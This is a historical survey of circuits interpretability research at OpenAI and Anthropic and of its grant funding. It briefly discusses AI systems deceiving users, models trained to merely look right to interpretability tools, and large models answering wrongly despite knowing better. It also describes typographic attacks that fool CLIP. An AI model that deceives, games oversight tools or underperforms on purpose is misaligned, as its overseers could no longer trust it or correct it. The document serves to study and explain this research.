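Chris Olah led Clarity, OpenAI's interpretability team, from 2018 until 2020, according to Fortune (2026). The team's main project was to explain InceptionV1 neuron by neuron and weight by weight. It published the results in the Circuits thread, which eventually had nine articles.

### A small team and its volunteers

OpenAI treated the work as safety research. In *Introducing Activation Atlases*, OpenAI's 2019 announcement of the project, Olah and Schubert described the collaboration with Google as relevant to safety. They wrote that the atlases had worked better than they expected and made them more optimistic that people could understand vision models in a strong sense. They also invited readers who wanted to understand how models work internally to apply for jobs at OpenAI.

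*Zoom In* had six authors in March 2020, all at OpenAI: Olah, Nick Cammarata, Ludwig Schubert, Gabriel Goh, Michael Petrov and Shan Carter. By the time of Olah's conference talk in mid-2020, Carter had moved to another organisation, leaving a team of five. Chelsea Voss, also at OpenAI, co-wrote several later articles.

In 2018, Olah began trying to explain neurons by their weights and built the first tools for doing so. Goh then found the first pattern that recurs across circuits, in which negative weights make a neuron more specialised. Cammarata took on larger circuits and spent months on the neurons that detect curves, while Schubert analysed the high-low frequency detectors. Petrov and Carter, with some of the others, built the software.

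Five or six people could not study 10,000 neurons closely, so the team opened the project to volunteers through a public chat channel. Newcomers could ask there for a small project or propose an article. Contributors who had written earlier articles decided what to include, and Distill would bring in an uninvolved editor if they disagreed. The channel had more than 600 members by January 2021, when Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) published *Curve Circuits*, but most members only read along. Distill lists nine authors for the thread, two of whom, Ben Egan and Swee Kiat Lim, came from outside the company. Distill also invited critical comments from experts in neighbouring fields, but the thread's page lists none.

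Neuroscientists also influenced the work. In 2019 Brian Wandell pressed the team about studying neurons in families and about tuning curves, which plot how a neuron's response changes as a stimulus changes. Both ideas became central to the team's work on curve-detecting neurons.

### Olah's case for safety

Olah's main reason for this work was to audit networks before release. According to Evan Hubinger's 2019 account, which Hubinger stressed was his own interpretation, Olah also hoped that engineers would come to design networks deliberately instead of by trial and error. He compared the field to people who have only built bridges by piling up wood. They may see nothing to worry about in a bigger bridge until someone shows them what a structural analysis looks like.

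Interpretability might also let developers train a network on how it reaches an answer. Olah and his coauthors had already noted that such training could produce a network that merely looks right in the interface. A more distant idea was "microscope AI", in which developers would train a network to make predictions, study what it had learned, and act on that knowledge themselves instead of letting the system act. Olah thought such systems were unlikely to compete with ones that act on their own, so he did not rely on this idea.

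All of this requires that people can understand large networks, and Hubinger reported that Olah was unusual among AI safety researchers in believing this was possible. Olah expected that a network translated into readable code would be enormous, perhaps as long as the Linux kernel, but faithful. He thought medium-sized networks were confusing because they lacked the capacity to form proper concepts, and that better networks might be easier to understand. He had found InceptionV1 clearer than AlexNet, an older and weaker image classifier. Extrapolating well beyond his experience with image classifiers, he guessed that this trend would continue until roughly human-level performance, after which networks would use concepts that were still crisp but alien to people.

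Olah accepted that a better understanding of networks would probably speed up AI development. He argued that this would happen mainly if deliberate design worked better than automated trial and error, in which case the gain in safety would be large too.

### Three claims about neural networks

Olah and colleagues organized *Zoom In* around three claims that they called speculative. They took the format from the biologist Theodor Schwann, who summarized cell theory in three claims in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims are still accepted, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah's team thought that stating a strong version of an idea was useful even if the idea might be false.

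The essay's first claim was that features are the basic units of neural networks and that researchers can study them rigorously. Many researchers doubted this. Some had found that image classifiers rely heavily on texture, and others had found that neurons that seemed meaningful did not represent what they appeared to. The team replied that it had spent thousands of hours looking at neurons and was convinced that most are understandable. Outsiders can't easily assess that experience, but they can check the essay's three worked examples: curve detectors, high-low frequency detectors and a neuron that responds to dogs' heads in any pose.

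The second claim was that weights connect features into circuits that people can also understand. The dog-head neuron comes from the most elaborate example, a circuit that spans four layers. Over three layers, InceptionV1 has one set of neurons for dogs' heads that face left and a mirrored set for heads that face right, although it could have detected heads from any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. Each set inhibits the other, and a later neuron responds to heads facing either way. The team found this arrangement in several networks and suspected that such recurring patterns, which it called motifs, might eventually matter more than individual circuits. But the account of the dog circuit was incomplete, because parts of heads also affect the later neurons by more direct routes.

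The third claim, universality, was that similar features and circuits form in different networks. It had the weakest support, and the team called the evidence anecdotal. They had found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four image classifiers with different designs, and a few simple features also appeared in networks trained to recognise places instead of objects. All these features came from the early layers of image networks. The team had not compared the weights between several layers of each network, which would be necessary to show that the circuits match as well.

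Circuits research could continue without universality, but it would be much less useful. If universality is true, researchers can build a catalogue of features, like a periodic table, and use it on each new network. If it is mostly false, they have to start again whenever an important new model comes out.

### Ten neurons that detect curves

The team argued for the first claim most carefully in its work on curves. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) studied ten neurons in mixed3b, a fairly early layer of InceptionV1. They all respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, but each responds most strongly to a different orientation. The team hoped curves would persuade sceptics, because researchers already agreed that networks have edge detectors and curves are only a little more complicated than edges. Curves are also easy to draw, which allows controlled experiments.

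Feature visualization produced curves for these neurons every time, even when the program was set to favor varied images. To check whether anything else activated them, Cammarata took one neuron, number 379, and labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each had activated it. He sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way, and images with no relevant curve. The strongest activations reliably came from curves, and weaker ones often came from curves that were too flat or slightly turned.

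Strong activations are rare, however. The neuron is active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and Cammarata could see no curve in many of the images that activated it weakly. The team therefore asked how much each level of activation contributes to the neuron's average output:

contribution of level a = a × p(a)

Here p(a) is how often the neuron reaches that level. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the output. The team attributed the rest to noise and labelling errors. Cammarata had looked at so many curves that he began to see afterimages. When the team visualized which earlier neurons had contributed, faint curves appeared in many of the images he had marked as having none. The explanation is reasonable, but it relies on feature visualization again, so it is not fully independent of the first test.

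The other experiments gave clearer results. When the team rotated an image, one curve neuron gradually stopped firing as the neuron for the next orientation started. Simple drawings of curves produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average, and changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. Drawings of angles activated the neurons less, but the activation grew as the team rounded off the corner. One weakness was that barely visible changes to a curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

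These tests make it unlikely that the neurons often serve a second function, though they can't rule out a rare one. The ten neurons don't cover every orientation, though neurons that respond to two orientations partly fill the gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later identified curve features in the layer that the neuron-by-neuron work had missed.

### How the weights build a curve

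InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors in stages. Early neurons respond to edges and short lines. Neurons in the next layers combine these into simple curve detectors, which also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way. The detectors in layer mixed3b combine the simple ones and no longer respond to those opposite curves.

In the last step, a 5-by-5 grid of weights connects each simple curve detector to each detector in mixed3b. If the two neurons prefer the same orientation, the large positive weights in the grid form a curve, so the later neuron adds up evidence for small pieces of curve that run in the right direction at each point along an arc. If the simple detector prefers the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative, so a curve facing the wrong way inhibits the later neuron. The whole pattern rotates with the later neuron's preferred orientation. The grids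 simplify the network slightly, because the team multiplied two successive steps together and ignored an operation between them that sets negative values to zero.

Olah tested this explanation by building curve detectors without training. He wrote a short program that filled in the weights of an empty network according to the team's understanding, covering hundreds of neurons over five layers. *Curve Circuits* reports that the handwritten neurons responded to drawn curves of many sizes and orientations in approximately the same way as InceptionV1's.

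This experiment is probably the best evidence in the thread. People can easily come up with a convincing explanation for weights they have already seen, but an explanation that missed an important step would be unlikely to produce a working detector. The experiment shows that the method the team described is enough to detect curves, though InceptionV1 may also use other methods. The real neurons also have many smaller weights whose role the team did not understand.

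### The cat neuron and the car circuit

Two other examples in *Zoom In* had more influence on later research, although the team studied them less thoroughly. One was neuron 55 in layer mixed4e, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues presented it as a warning that careful study of a neuron does not always reveal a single concept. They suggested that researchers could either train networks that don't form such neurons or "unfold" an existing network into a larger one in which every neuron has one meaning. Researchers later pursued the second idea with sparse autoencoders.

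The other was the car feature that seems to spread from its own neuron into several dog neurons. InceptionV1 had a clean car neuron before it mixed the feature with others, so the team concluded that the mixing was useful to the network because it saved neurons, rather than a failure to tell cars from dogs.

The team gave a geometric reason why this could work. If two features lie along directions at right angles, later neurons can read one without picking up any of the other. A layer of n neurons can hold at most n directions that are all at right angles to each other, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network that tolerates a little interference can therefore store many more features than it has neurons.

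The geometry is sound, but it shows only that networks could do this. The essay's only evidence that InceptionV1 does was a single circuit, and Cammarata himself rejected this reading of the circuit in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026).

### Microscope and CLIP

In April 2020 OpenAI released Microscope, a website with visualizations of every neuron in eight or nine well-known vision models (the announcement gives both numbers). The code for making these visualizations was already public, but processing whole networks could take hundreds of hours on graphics processors. Microscope let anyone look up a neuron in seconds. Each neuron had its own web address, so readers could check a claim about a car detector by going straight to the neuron.

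The addresses also made clear which network a researcher meant, since at least five versions of InceptionV1 were in circulation. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* reports that a popular copy, converted for different software, contained small errors that significantly changed its behaviour.

The team then turned to CLIP, the much more capable image-and-text model that OpenAI announced in January 2021. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) reported that some neurons in CLIP's image-processing half respond to an idea in whatever form it appears. One responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and pictures of the word "spider". A comparable neuron in InceptionV1 responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings of them. The team compared the CLIP neurons to cells that neuroscientists had found in the human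 brain in 2005, one of which responded to photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name.

The team labelled about 650 images by hand for one neuron that responds to Donald Trump. More than 90% of the images that activated it by over 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. It responded more weakly to associates such as Mike Pence. The team also checked a random sample of 50 neurons from the same layer and judged 76% interpretable and 18% polysemantic, and did not yet understand the other 6%. Because the sample was so small, the true share of interpretable neurons could be anywhere from 64% to 88%. The figures also depend on someone's judgement of whether the things that activate a neuron belong to one broad topic or are unrelated.

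The findings had practical uses. One neuron responds to both piggy banks and the characters "$$$", and the team found that writing dollar signs over a photograph of a dog could make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. When the team wrote "iPod" eight times across a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5%. OpenAI also reported a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism, and a neuron that responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas.

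Studying single neurons also left some of CLIP's abilities unexplained. CLIP could often identify a photograph as taken in San Francisco, and sometimes even identify the neighbourhood, but the team never found a San Francisco neuron or an obvious combination of neurons that explained this. The work on CLIP also mostly described what neurons respond to, and did not trace how the weights produce those responses in as much detail as the team had for curves.

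### Thirty per cent of InceptionV1

In Bergal and Beckstead's October 2021 call for proposals, Olah estimated that researchers had reverse engineered about 30% of InceptionV1's neurons. He considered InceptionV1 by far the closest thing to a fully reverse-engineered network. The largest circuit anyone had worked out, the one for curves, had about 50,000 parameters.

Olah suggested three ways to define full understanding. It could mean having a theory of every neuron and showing, layer by layer, that the weights turn the features in one layer into those in the next. It could also mean being able to explain every parameter, or being able to rebuild the network by hand without looking at the original. He thought the team had roughly met all three standards for the curve circuits, but that nobody had met any of them for a whole network of any complexity.

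Olah's count in mid-2020 had already come to about 30%, so the share had not visibly grown in more than a year, although the team had spent part of that time writing up old results and studying CLIP. Coverage was also uneven, at about 80% in the early layers and therefore below 30% in the later ones, where the features are more complex and harder to test with simple drawings.

The amount of labour gave critics good reason to doubt that the approach could scale. The team had expected to spend a week on the curve detectors but spent months. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion parameters, 3.5 million times as many as the curve circuit. Goh and colleagues also had trouble making feature visualization work on the largest CLIP models and did not know why, so they concentrated on a medium-sized one.

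*Curve Detectors* answers the worry about labour by arguing that researchers can usually grasp the basics of a family of neurons at a glance, and that the team had understood the curve detectors this way from the start. That may be true, but a quick look at a visualization and a few photographs is much weaker evidence than the months of tests that made the curve results convincing. Researchers who skip such tests to save time lose much of the reason to trust their results.

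Olah called scaling the main weakness of the approach. He hoped that networks contain structure that would make them easier to understand. For example, the curve detectors are rotated copies of one another, so someone who understands one largely understands them all, and symmetries like this can simplify circuits in the early layers by up to a factor of 50. Language models might also have large families of similar neurons, or separate parts of which an auditor would need to inspect only a few. In 2021 these were still research proposals. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, commented on the call that he was very excited about work on small parts of models even if it paid little attention to scale, partly because it could provide compelling warnings about future risks.

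### The team breaks up

By then the Clarity team no longer existed in its original form. When Goh and colleagues published the CLIP article in March 2021, Goh, Cammarata, Voss and Petrov were still at OpenAI, but Carter was at Observable, a data visualization company, and the article listed no affiliation for Olah or Schubert. By August, according to 80,000 Hours, Olah was continuing the work at Anthropic, a new AI company. The thread ended with some planned articles unpublished, including a detailed study of the dog-head circuit and a comparison of curve detectors across networks. The comparison would have been the first serious test of universality.

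## Anthropic and the move to language models, 2021 to 2022

Chris Olah left OpenAI in December 2020 and joined several colleagues in founding Anthropic, a company that trains large AI models and studies how to make them safe. Anthropic made interpretability one of its main research areas from the start, and its team worked on language models instead of image classifiers.

### Founders and investors

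Dario Amodei, formerly OpenAI's vice-president of research, became Anthropic's chief executive. His sister Daniela Amodei, formerly OpenAI's vice-president of safety and policy, became president. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* reported that at least nine other OpenAI employees joined them. When it announced its first funding round, Anthropic (2021) listed circuits and multimodal neurons among its staff's earlier research. But Olah was the only one of the six people who wrote *Zoom In* to be among the 25 who wrote Anthropic's first interpretability paper that December. The paper's other three core researchers, Nelson Elhage, Neel Nanda and Catherine Olsson, had not written for the Circuits thread.

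Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. According to AI Business, the other investors included Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, James McClave of Infotech and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. In the 2021 interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, from 80,000 Hours, Olah stressed that Tallinn cared a lot about AI safety and that individuals, not venture capital firms, had joined him. Anthropic then had 17 employees and no office.

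Anthropic raised a much larger round of $580 million in April 2022, led by Sam Bankman-Fried, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Tallinn and McClave invested again. By then Anthropic had around 40 employees.

Most of this money was probably not for interpretability. Olah told 80,000 Hours that the company was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on its computing cluster, which it needed mainly to train large models. The interpretability team got salaries, engineers and early access to those models.

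### Research before products

Anthropic had no product to sell in 2021, and Olah expected it to concentrate on research for the near future. He argued that interpretability could still have commercial value. Models had recently become capable enough to be useful, but nobody could rely on them or knew how they worked, and a company that solved this problem might make money from it. This was only a hope, and the investors' interest in safety probably mattered more at this stage.

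Olah's main argument was about safety. He expected other companies to build large models whatever Anthropic did, and he thought these models differed in kind from small ones. For example, some of the largest models gave wrong answers to questions they could demonstrably answer correctly. Small models that can barely produce a coherent sentence don't have this problem, so researchers can't study it in them. Olah estimated that safety researchers who rely on other people's models are one to three years behind the newest models, with academics the furthest behind. He cited his own work on CLIP as research that had required a state-of-the-art model.

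Olah also had a scientific reason to combine interpretability with the training of large models. A model's average error falls smoothly as the model grows, but particular abilities, such as some kinds of arithmetic, can appear suddenly. He suspected that a circuit forms abruptly inside the model at these points, and he wanted to look for it.

Olah sympathised with the concern that a safety company which trains large models also encourages others to build them. He argued that Anthropic would add little to an existing trend, and that safety research might be many times more effective on the largest models, though he had no measurements to support this.

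Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic's founders had made interpretability central to the company's direction and had "crucially" focused it on language models. He was writing as chief executive, after the company had gained a reputation for such work, but his account agrees with what the company did at the time. Anthropic named interpretability among its aims in its first announcement and published a long paper on the subject within seven months.

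### The residual stream and the attention head

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues set out to do for language models what the Distill series had done for InceptionV1. The paper was the first on the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the website that Anthropic's team used in place of a journal. Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one.

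A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token. The list starts as a representation of the token, and each layer reads from it and adds its own result. After the last layer, the model converts the list for the latest token into a score for every possible next token. Elhage and colleagues called this running total the residual stream. Because layers only add to it, information from an early layer stays available to every later layer unless one of them cancels it. Researchers can therefore multiply out the weights to find how strongly any early part of the model affects any later part, even if many layers lie between them.

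Transformers have two kinds of layer. One consists of ordinary neurons, much like those in InceptionV1, and handles each token separately. The other consists of attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head's output for the token at position i is:

output(i) = Σⱼ A(i, j) · W x(j)

Here x(j) is the residual stream at an earlier position j (or at i itself), and A(i, j) is the share of the head's attention that goes to that position. The shares add up to 1. The matrix W determines what the head copies from a position and how it writes this into the stream. The head calculates the shares A with different weights, by comparing the stream at the two positions. Elhage and colleagues therefore split each head into two circuits that they could study separately. The "query-key" circuit determines which positions the head attends to, and the "output-value" circuit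 determines what it copies from them.

They tested this approach on very small models, with one or two layers and no ordinary neurons. (GPT-3 has 96 attention layers and 96 layers of neurons.) In a one-layer model, each head links an earlier token, the current token and a possible next token. One head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". But it also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely, an error that would be hard to explain from the model's output alone. The split explains it. Both "in" and "at" make the head attend to "keep", and "keep" raises the scores of both "mind" and "bay", regardless of the current word.

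But even this tiny model has too many such links for a person to take in. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table of what one head copies has roughly 2.5 billion entries. The team compared itself to someone who knows how a large database works but can't remember everything in it.

### How an induction head continues a text

Two-layer models can do something that one-layer models can't. Suppose each word is one token, and a model has read "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" and must predict the next word.

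At each word, a head in the first layer adds a record of the previous word to the stream. At "sat", for example, it records that the previous word was "cat".

When the model reaches the second "cat", a head in the second layer searches the earlier positions for one with the record "the previous word was cat". It finds the match at "sat" and copies that word, which raises the score of "sat" as the next word. If the text does continue with "sat", the same two heads then find "on", and they can repeat the whole sentence this way.

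Elhage and colleagues called the second head an induction head because it predicts that what followed a word before will follow it again. The mechanism needs two layers because the first head must write its record before the second can search for it. In a one-layer model, a head at the second "cat" could find the first "cat" but could not move from there to the word after it.

An induction head doesn't rely on which words usually go together, so it should work on nonsense too. The team gave the model sequences of random tokens, repeated three times, where knowledge of English would not help, and the heads still attended to the right positions. The weights of all the induction heads also had the mathematical properties that the explanation predicts, which indicate matching in one circuit and copying in the other.

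The paper contained an error caused by a bug in the team's software, which had hidden some of the connections between heads. The team later published a correction beside the article, with an account of the bug, explaining that two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens. The basic mechanism still held, but the model was less simple than the original diagram suggested. An outside reviewer probably would not have caught the bug, since it was in a software library.

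### Learning from context

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) suggested in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads, which repeat phrases in toy models, might also account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. In-context learning is a model's ability to use what it has read so far to predict what comes next. It allows a user to teach a model a task with a few examples in the prompt, without retraining it.

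Anthropic researchers followed 34 models through training and measured each model's in-context learning as the difference between its average error at the 50th and the 500th token of a text. In models with more than one layer, this difference jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and stayed there. The error is measured in natural logarithms, so a difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads appeared during the same period. One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

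The models' predictions changed as one would expect. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, they became better at completing "Dursleys" when the name had appeared earlier, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

Induction heads and in-context learning could have appeared together because of a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened on the models. They changed the design of some models so that a head could match a token's neighbour without help from an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it sooner. The team also removed attention heads one at a time from small trained models. In those without ordinary neurons, almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads, which is strong causal evidence. In those with ordinary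 neurons, removing the heads also clearly reduced in-context learning, but the neurons may work together with the heads, so it is harder to say how much of the ability comes from the heads alone.

The team did not run the removal experiment on its large models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. Induction heads and in-context learning appeared together in these models too, but the team had saved as few as 15 snapshots of each model's training, so the timing is less precise. The team also raised a plausible alternative explanation. Models may be learning at this point to combine heads across layers in general, and induction heads may be only one of several useful combinations that result. Large models have many more heads, so they have more room for other combinations.

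Some heads in the largest model also did more than copy. One attended from a word in a French or German sentence to the matching place in the English version. Another worked on lists in which each line paired a month or colour with an animal or fruit, followed by a number for the type of pair. It gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the correct type. Both heads also passed the random-token test for induction heads. These examples make it plausible that a head that matches exact words can also match similar meanings, but a few chosen examples can't show how much in-context learning works this way.

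The claim about small models is therefore well supported, and the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models is a reasonable guess. The heads are common. Nanda, by then a former member of the team, told the podcast AXRP that they had appeared in every transformer the team had examined. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) still described the evidence for their existence as robust, but noted that researchers knew relatively little about how they form and how varied they are.

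Olah had wanted to find a circuit responsible for a sudden change in a model's abilities, and within a year of Anthropic's launch he had a good candidate in induction heads.

### Five features in two dimensions

The team made much less progress with ordinary neurons, although the layers that contain them hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. A few neurons had clear meanings, but according to Amodei the vast majority responded to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts. The team suspected that the cause was superposition, which *Zoom In* had proposed on the evidence of a single circuit. The structure of transformers made this explanation more plausible. Each layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so by the middle of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions 100 to 1.

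Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether a network would really store more features than it has room for. They invented the features, so they knew the right answer in advance. Each feature was a number that was usually zero and otherwise lay somewhere between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze the list of features, x, into fewer dimensions and then recover it:

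x′ = max(0, WᵀWx + b)

The matrix W gives every feature a direction in the smaller space. Its transpose, Wᵀ, reads each feature back by measuring how far the stored point lies along that feature's direction. The constants b, called biases, shift the results, and the final step replaces negative values with zero.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on how rare they were. When the features were always active, it stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

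Adjacent directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, each other feature gets a false reading equal to the cosine of its angle from feature 1. That is 0.309 for the two neighbours and −0.809 for the two features further away. The final step sets negative readings to zero. A bias of −0.309 brings the neighbours' readings to zero as well and reduces feature 1's reading to 0.691.

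| | Feature 1 (0°) | Feature 2 (72°) | Feature 3 (144°) | Feature 4 (216°) | Feature 5 (288°) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only feature 1 active: reading | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| After the bias and the cut at zero | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Features 1 and 3 active: reading | 0.191 | 0.618 | 0.191 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| After the bias and the cut at zero | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network now identifies the right feature but gives it too low a value, and any feature with a value below 0.309 is lost. The networks in the experiment reduced this loss by using a small negative bias and slightly longer directions.

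The cut at zero is essential because it removes the error from negative interference when only one feature is active at a time. Without it, every false reading, positive or negative, would count as an error, and the network would perform best by storing only as many features as it has dimensions.

The method fails when several features are active at once, because their false readings add up. The lower half of the table shows what happens when features 1 and 3 are both fully active. Each lowers the other's reading to 0.191, which the bias then removes. Feature 2 lies between them and gets 0.309 from each, which is enough to remain after the bias is applied. The network therefore outputs only feature 2, which isn't in the input. If all five features are equally active, their directions cancel out and the output is the same as for an empty input.

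Superposition is therefore worth using only if features are rarely active at the same time. If each of five independent features is active 10% of the time, two or more are active together in about 8% of cases. If each is active half the time, this rises to 81%.

In larger experiments with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, networks again stored features as opposite pairs, two per dimension, across a wide range of feature rarity. Features that never occurred together tended to end up opposite each other, while features that often occurred together got separate dimensions if there were enough dimensions. This fits the earlier guess about the car feature in InceptionV1's dog neurons.

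Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition can happen in a trained network and explained why, but they did not show that it happens in language models. They chose features that were rare and more numerous than the dimensions because they believed real features are like this. Many experiments also used independent features, which are easier to analyse, although the team expected many real features to be correlated. They warned that the neat geometry might be partly specific to the toy model and that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks, a question Cammarata reopened in 2026. Still, the paper gave researchers a definite problem to work on, and sparse autoencoders became the best-known attempt to solve it. The toy model is still useful as a test because its true features are known. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) used it to check a new method of taking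 networks apart.

### A wider audience

Language models brought in researchers whom the image work had not reached. In February 2023, 14 months after *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* came out, Olah added a summary of follow-up research to it. The summary listed work by nine other people or groups. Several had continued the team's research, for instance by tracing a more complex circuit of attention heads or testing the account of induction heads more rigorously. The Distill series page, by comparison, lists no outside comments.

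Induction heads also interested people who did not mainly work on interpretability. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed that a repeated mechanism like an induction head could learn a simple statistical model from its context. The philosopher Raphaël Millière and others cited induction heads in the debate about whether language models understand anything, because they are a concrete example of a network following an algorithm. Nanda told AXRP that researchers working on S4, a proposed rival to the transformer, had compared their design with induction heads and perhaps taken inspiration from them. This worried him because it suggested that interpretability could help people build more powerful models. All three groups were interested in how models learn from context, which research on curve detectors could not have explained.

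The switch to language models may not deserve all the credit. Olah chose the examples in his summary, and there were only nine. Language models were attracting more researchers of every kind in these years, so work on them would have found a larger audience even if it had been no better. Anthropic also made the work easy to follow, with exercises, software and a set of videos. The forum post *Transformer Circuits* describes watching all the videos and finding them fascinating, but people on AI safety forums had been interested in Olah's work since at least 2019.

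Distill articles typically had tens of thousands of readers, and it is not clear that the new papers had more. But more of the new papers' readers could use the results. Few people in 2021 still needed to know how a 2014 image classifier detects curves, while anyone who worked on transformers had a reason to care about attention heads. The smallest models also took little compute to train.

As the audience for this work grew, the share of a network that researchers could explain fell. Olah had estimated that about 30% of the neurons in InceptionV1 could be explained. In language models, the Anthropic team could explain some attention heads but very few neurons, and Elhage and colleagues estimated that their methods could explain less than a third of a standard transformer's parameters.

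## Grants and public money outside the companies, 2017 to 2026

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paid for most of the circuits work up to 2021. Outside money began to matter in October 2021, when Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving) invited researchers to apply for up to $1 million each. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz.

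### Small sums before 2021

Few dedicated grants from before 2021 are on public record. One is the $25,000 that Open Philanthropy gave to the Distill Prize in 2017. Open Philanthropy described clear explanation of machine learning as important work that institutions often fail to support. It estimated that without the grant, there was a 60% chance the prize would go ahead equally well and a 10% chance it would not happen at all.

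The following year, Open Philanthropy chose seven PhD students from more than 180 applicants for a fellowship in AI, and expected to spend about $1,245,000 on them over five years. One was Ruth Fong, an Oxford student who wanted to understand and improve the internal representations of deep networks. Open Philanthropy was looking for good researchers who cared about the long-term effects of AI, so its choice of Fong doesn't show that it had singled out interpretability.

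Dedicated grants for interpretability were probably small in these years, but academics may have had other money for it. A university researcher can study neural networks on a departmental salary or a general computer science grant, and grant databases seldom describe such funding in enough detail to identify the subject.

### The October 2021 call

Beckstead and Bergal ran Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for proposals, which covered four directions: measuring and forecasting the risks of AI, improving human feedback, interpretability, and making models truthful and honest. Anyone could apply, including people working independently, for up to $1 million over two years. Proposals were due on January 10, 2022. Grantees had to send a three-page progress report every six months. Each grant covered a single project and was not renewable, though Open Philanthropy might invite grantees who did outstanding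 work to apply for more.

Chris Olah wrote the interpretability section, which Bergal and Beckstead posted. By then he worked at Anthropic, so an employee of one company described what outsiders should do to win a grant, although Open Philanthropy made the decisions. Olah set six criteria for projects:

- The research should translate a network's parameters into algorithms that people can understand.
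- Rigorous understanding of a small part is better than looser understanding of the whole.
- The methods should be able to find algorithms that nobody expected, without assuming in advance what the network computes.
- The methods should work on standard networks that people actually use.
- There should be a plausible path from the methods to a full mechanistic understanding.
- With enough human effort, the methods should scale to a whole network, so the work must not grow exponentially with its size.

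These criteria fit the Circuits thread closely. Olah's team had spent months on ten curve detectors, which meets the preference for rigour better than a quick look at thousands of neurons would. The rule against prior assumptions would exclude most studies that use probes. But Olah did not ask applicants to show that their methods outperformed simpler ones on any practical task.

He recommended that newcomers search for new features and circuits because the risk is low, since people who look for them reliably find some. He also thought the search would keep researchers honest, because a major danger in interpretability is describing things that don't correspond to what happens in the model. More ambitiously, he hoped that a complete account of one modern network might make society much more willing to pay for such work. Getting started could be awkward, though. Evan Murphy, who was trying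 to reproduce results from the Circuits thread, commented under the post that just finding the code notebooks had taken longer than expected.

Olah also listed questions that mattered especially for safety, such as how language models store facts, what happens inside them when they learn from context, and whether a model is deliberately deceiving its users. He suggested that deliberate deception might mean the model internally represents a statement as false and produces it anyway. Five years later, another funder based a programme on almost the same definition.

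### Who received the money

Open Philanthropy announced the awards in April 2022. An early version of its *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* listed a total of $14,459,002, which was updated to $15,700,072 in March 2024. Both figures cover all four directions and a few other projects, not just interpretability.

The two lists of interpretability recipients also differ. Both include David Bau of Northeastern University, Eugene Belilovsky of Concordia University, Roger Grosse of the University of Toronto, and Ruth Fong, who had by then moved to Princeton. The early list also includes Monte MacDiarmid and Kevin Wang, with no institution for either. Open Philanthropy later removed both names and added Surya Ganguli of Stanford, without explaining the changes.

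The lists don't give individual sums. The early version names 24 recipients, six for interpretability, and the later one names 23, five for interpretability. If every recipient got the same amount, interpretability received about $3.5 million on either version. The true figure could easily be a million or two higher or lower, since a lone researcher usually needs less than a university laboratory.

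Bau became the most regular recipient. In November 2022, seven months after the first awards, Open Philanthropy gave Northeastern $562,128 over two years for his research on interpreting large language models. It added $116,072 in September 2023 for a postdoctoral position for Sam Marks, according to Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. Longterm Wiki's *Northeastern University — Large Language Model Interpretability Research (2024)* dates a further grant of $1,095,017 over two years to May 2024. The three grants total almost $1.8 million, on top of Bau's unknown share of the 2022 awards. Together, such grants let a university group hire people for several years, which a single project grant doesn't allow.

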